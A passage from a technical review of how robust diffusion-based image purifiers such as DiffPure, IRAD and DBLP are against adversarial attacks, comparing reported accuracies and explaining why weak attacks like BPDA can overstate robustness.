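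BPDA is an even less reliable guide. Cao and colleagues measured 87.06% accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA, barely less than under an oblivious attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes such results to BPDA's use of the identity function as a stand-in for the defence. The identity approximates JPEG and simple blurs fairly well because they leave most of an image unchanged, but diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images.

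Lee and Kim also attacked DISCO with gradients through the whole defence, and its robust accuracy fell to 0%. This independent end-to-end test confirms the result that Cao and colleagues measured. Only IRAD's inventors have reported 0% robust accuracy for IRAD, though they had no reason to exaggerate its weakness.

### Why two weak parts might look strong together

There is a reasonable case that IRAD and DiffPure complement each other. Even if the attack is flawed, it reduced 20-step DiffPure to 8% and IRAD to 0%, so it can defeat either one alone. IRAD corrects most perturbations that were not made for it, and reducing it to 0% requires a perturbation fitted closely to its gradient. Adding random noise before IRAD may disrupt that fit, leaving a weaker perturbation more like those IRAD was trained on. DiffPure would then protect IRAD from tailored perturbations, and IRAD would remove what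 the short diffusion pass leaves behind.

The same account also explains why the attack might be failing. If the noise changes IRAD's response from one draw to the next, a gradient computed from a single draw will often point in a poor direction, even though a perturbation that works on most draws may still exist. The multi-resolution defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan lost most of its apparent robustness once attackers accounted for its randomness and its voting rule. IRAD and DiffPure could likewise be protecting each other only until attackers account for the randomness.

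The results with 40 diffusion steps make this second explanation more likely. The end-to-end attack lowered accuracy by only 4.6 points, from 90.57% to 86.00%, while an oblivious attack on IRAD alone lowered it by 2.0 points. It would be surprising if full knowledge of the system helped the attacker so little, especially since 86% is 15 points above the best adversarially trained network in Cao and colleagues' list from RobustBench. Athalye and colleagues' warning signs don't include this comparison, but it points to the same kind of failure.

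Other research suggests that randomness provides much of DiffPure's apparent protection. Nie and colleagues tested a version that removes the noise deterministically. Clean accuracy rose from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They suggested that having less randomness made this version easier to attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested the idea more directly by giving the attacker control of the random elements. It concluded that diffusion purifiers mainly use randomness to avoid the most effective attack directions and lack the ability to purify perturbations.

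The measurements in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* partly agree. Purifiers rarely turned a perturbed image back into the original. More often, they produced similar outputs for different small perturbations of the same image, which can still help the classifier. Robust accuracy was about 46% under the strongest of these attacks, compared with 0% for an undefended network.

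### A precedent for stacking defences

Nie and colleagues had already reported that a different combination, DiffPure placed in front of an adversarially trained network, improved robust accuracy. Lee and Kim repeated the experiment with their stronger attack and found that the combination reduced it.

| Adversarially trained network | No DiffPure | 100 diffusion steps of noise | 200 diffusion steps of noise |
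|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
| Gowal and colleagues' network | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

Adding the purifier lowered the better network's robust accuracy by 11 to 16 points. The denoised pictures probably differ from those the network was trained on, and the attacker can also use the purifier to change the picture further. An apparent gain from combining two defences can become a loss under a better attack, so the gain from 8% to 74% needs an equally good test. This result does not show that IRAD harms DiffPure, however, because the ordinary classifier behind them was not robust to begin with.

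Another experiment by Lee and Kim helps explain how the short diffusion pass behaves. They compared two forms of guidance in GDMP, a related purifier that guides the denoising to keep the result close to the input. One form was based on squared error and the other on structural similarity.

| GDMP's guidance | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, averaged PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
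| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The closer the purifier's output is to its input, the better it preserves clean images, but the more of the perturbation it leaves in place. Evaluation with BPDA barely reveals the second effect. The last row is close to the 93.66% and 8.01% of 20-step DiffPure, which also changes the image very little. The combination's high clean accuracy therefore suggests that it relies mostly on IRAD, which has no robustness of its own, to remove the perturbation.

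### A fair test of the combination

A much better test is feasible. Lee and Kim could backpropagate through 20 denoising steps on a graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker could compute exact gradients through the fastest version of the combination. Longer versions would need checkpointing, which *ADBM* used in its attack on DiffPure. The evaluator would run PGD with many iterations, average the gradients over at least 20 draws, and increase the number of iterations and draws until accuracy stopped falling.

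A first test that takes less compute would reuse the perturbations that reduced 20-step DiffPure to 8%. Adding IRAD and classifying the same images again would show how many IRAD can repair when the attack already accounts for the diffusion pass. A low score would show that the combination is not robust, although a high score would not be enough to prove that it is.

The evaluation also needs a control for resampling. Cao and colleagues don't report DiffPure followed by DISCO, or by IRAD with its shifts switched off. Any denoiser trained on attacked images might produce a similar rise, so moving the sampling positions may contribute little. They also report no end-to-end test of the combination on ImageNet, where a faster DiffPure would be most useful.

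No one seems to have independently tested IRAD combined with 20 diffusion steps. Until someone does, it is hard to believe that the combination beats the 46.84% of a full diffusion pass, and a lower result seems more likely.

### Low-frequency attacks

In 2025, Kassis and colleagues introduced DiffBreak, an adaptive attack on diffusion purifiers. It builds smooth, low-frequency perturbations and uses LPIPS, the learned measure of visual difference, to keep them inconspicuous. Such perturbations look more like natural variation, so a denoiser is less likely to remove them.

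*TARO* (2026) tested DiffBreak on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, averaging over 20 draws. It reports 0.0% robust accuracy for a version of DiffPure and for a purifier that removes all the noise in one step. The paper's own purifier, also called TARO, remained substantially more robust. Unlike the usual attacks, DiffBreak does not limit each colour change to a fixed ε, so the 0.0% can't replace the 46.84% measured at 8/255. The result does show that the usual limit excludes perturbations that DiffPure cannot defend against.

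Adding IRAD seems unlikely to close this gap. Its reconstruction stage corrects low-frequency errors less well than high-frequency ones, and it was trained on PGD perturbations, which are generally less smooth. A low-frequency perturbation could therefore pass through both purifiers, although nobody appears to have tested this.

### Faster diffusion purifiers

The combination saves time by adding less noise. A more direct approach keeps the noise level the same and removes the noise in fewer steps. *ADBM* compares two ways of removing the noise, DDPM and DDIM, in a table that apparently describes DiffPure on CIFAR-10. DDPM adds fresh noise at every step, as the original DiffPure does, while DDIM can skip steps. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

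| Method | 1 denoising step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 91.80% / 41.41% | 92.38% / 42.16% | 92.18% / 41.02% | 93.50% / 41.21% |
| DDPM | 17.58% / – | 68.75% / 31.25% | 84.77% / 41.02% | 90.49% / 45.83% |

With DDIM, one step works almost as well as 100. Using one step would make purification up to a hundred times faster but lose about four points of robust accuracy compared with the slow random version. The slow version's 45.83% is close to Lee and Kim's 46.84%. If these figures hold, a single DDIM step is a simpler way to speed up DiffPure than adding IRAD, and there is better evidence for its robustness. However, DiffBreak's success against one-step denoising still applies.

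A newer approach trains the network for short denoising from the start. *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) adapts a consistency model, which learns to recover the clean picture from any noise level in one or a few steps. DBLP works on a compressed code of the image. Its training adds perturbations computed to fool a classifier and teaches the network to return the clean code. This fits the network better to its task but loses one of DiffPure's advantages, which is that DiffPure trains without attacks.

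On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-70-16, they report 94.8% clean accuracy and robust accuracy of 58.4% under L∞ attacks, 64.4% under L1 and 59.4% under L2. Their comparison lists DiffPure at 42.20% under L∞ attacks and ADBM's own purifier at 47.70%. These low baselines suggest a strong attack, and 58.4% is a more believable claim than 86%. However, 58.4% is still below the 70.72% of the best adversarially trained network in the same comparison.

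To restore detail lost in the short denoising, DBLP also gives its purifier maps of the picture's edges at several scales. If the program extracts these maps from the attacked image, they can carry the perturbation past the noise. GDMP's guidance also carried information from the input past the noise, and it lowered robust accuracy under a strong attack while hardly changing the BPDA result.

DBLP takes about 0.2 seconds per image, which its developers present as a step towards real-time use. At that speed, a camera system could process five frames a second, which is too slow for many uses. Cao and colleagues measured 0.13 seconds for the full DiffPure on an Nvidia A100 with CIFAR-10's tiny images, but the image sizes and equipment may differ, so the two times don't show which system is faster.

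Making diffusion purification more robust has so far tended to make it slower. Lee and Kim raised robust accuracy from 46.84% to 55.82% by purifying each image eight times, with little noise at first and more later, and averaging the predictions of ten such runs. This requires 4,700 denoising steps per image, which would take about six seconds for a CIFAR-10 image at the speed Cao and colleagues measured. An adversarially trained network of the same type still did ten points better under PGD. On ImageNet at 4/255, Lee and Kim's method reached 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 they listed. They used only 20 attack iterations there instead of 200, so this small lead may disappear under a longer attack.
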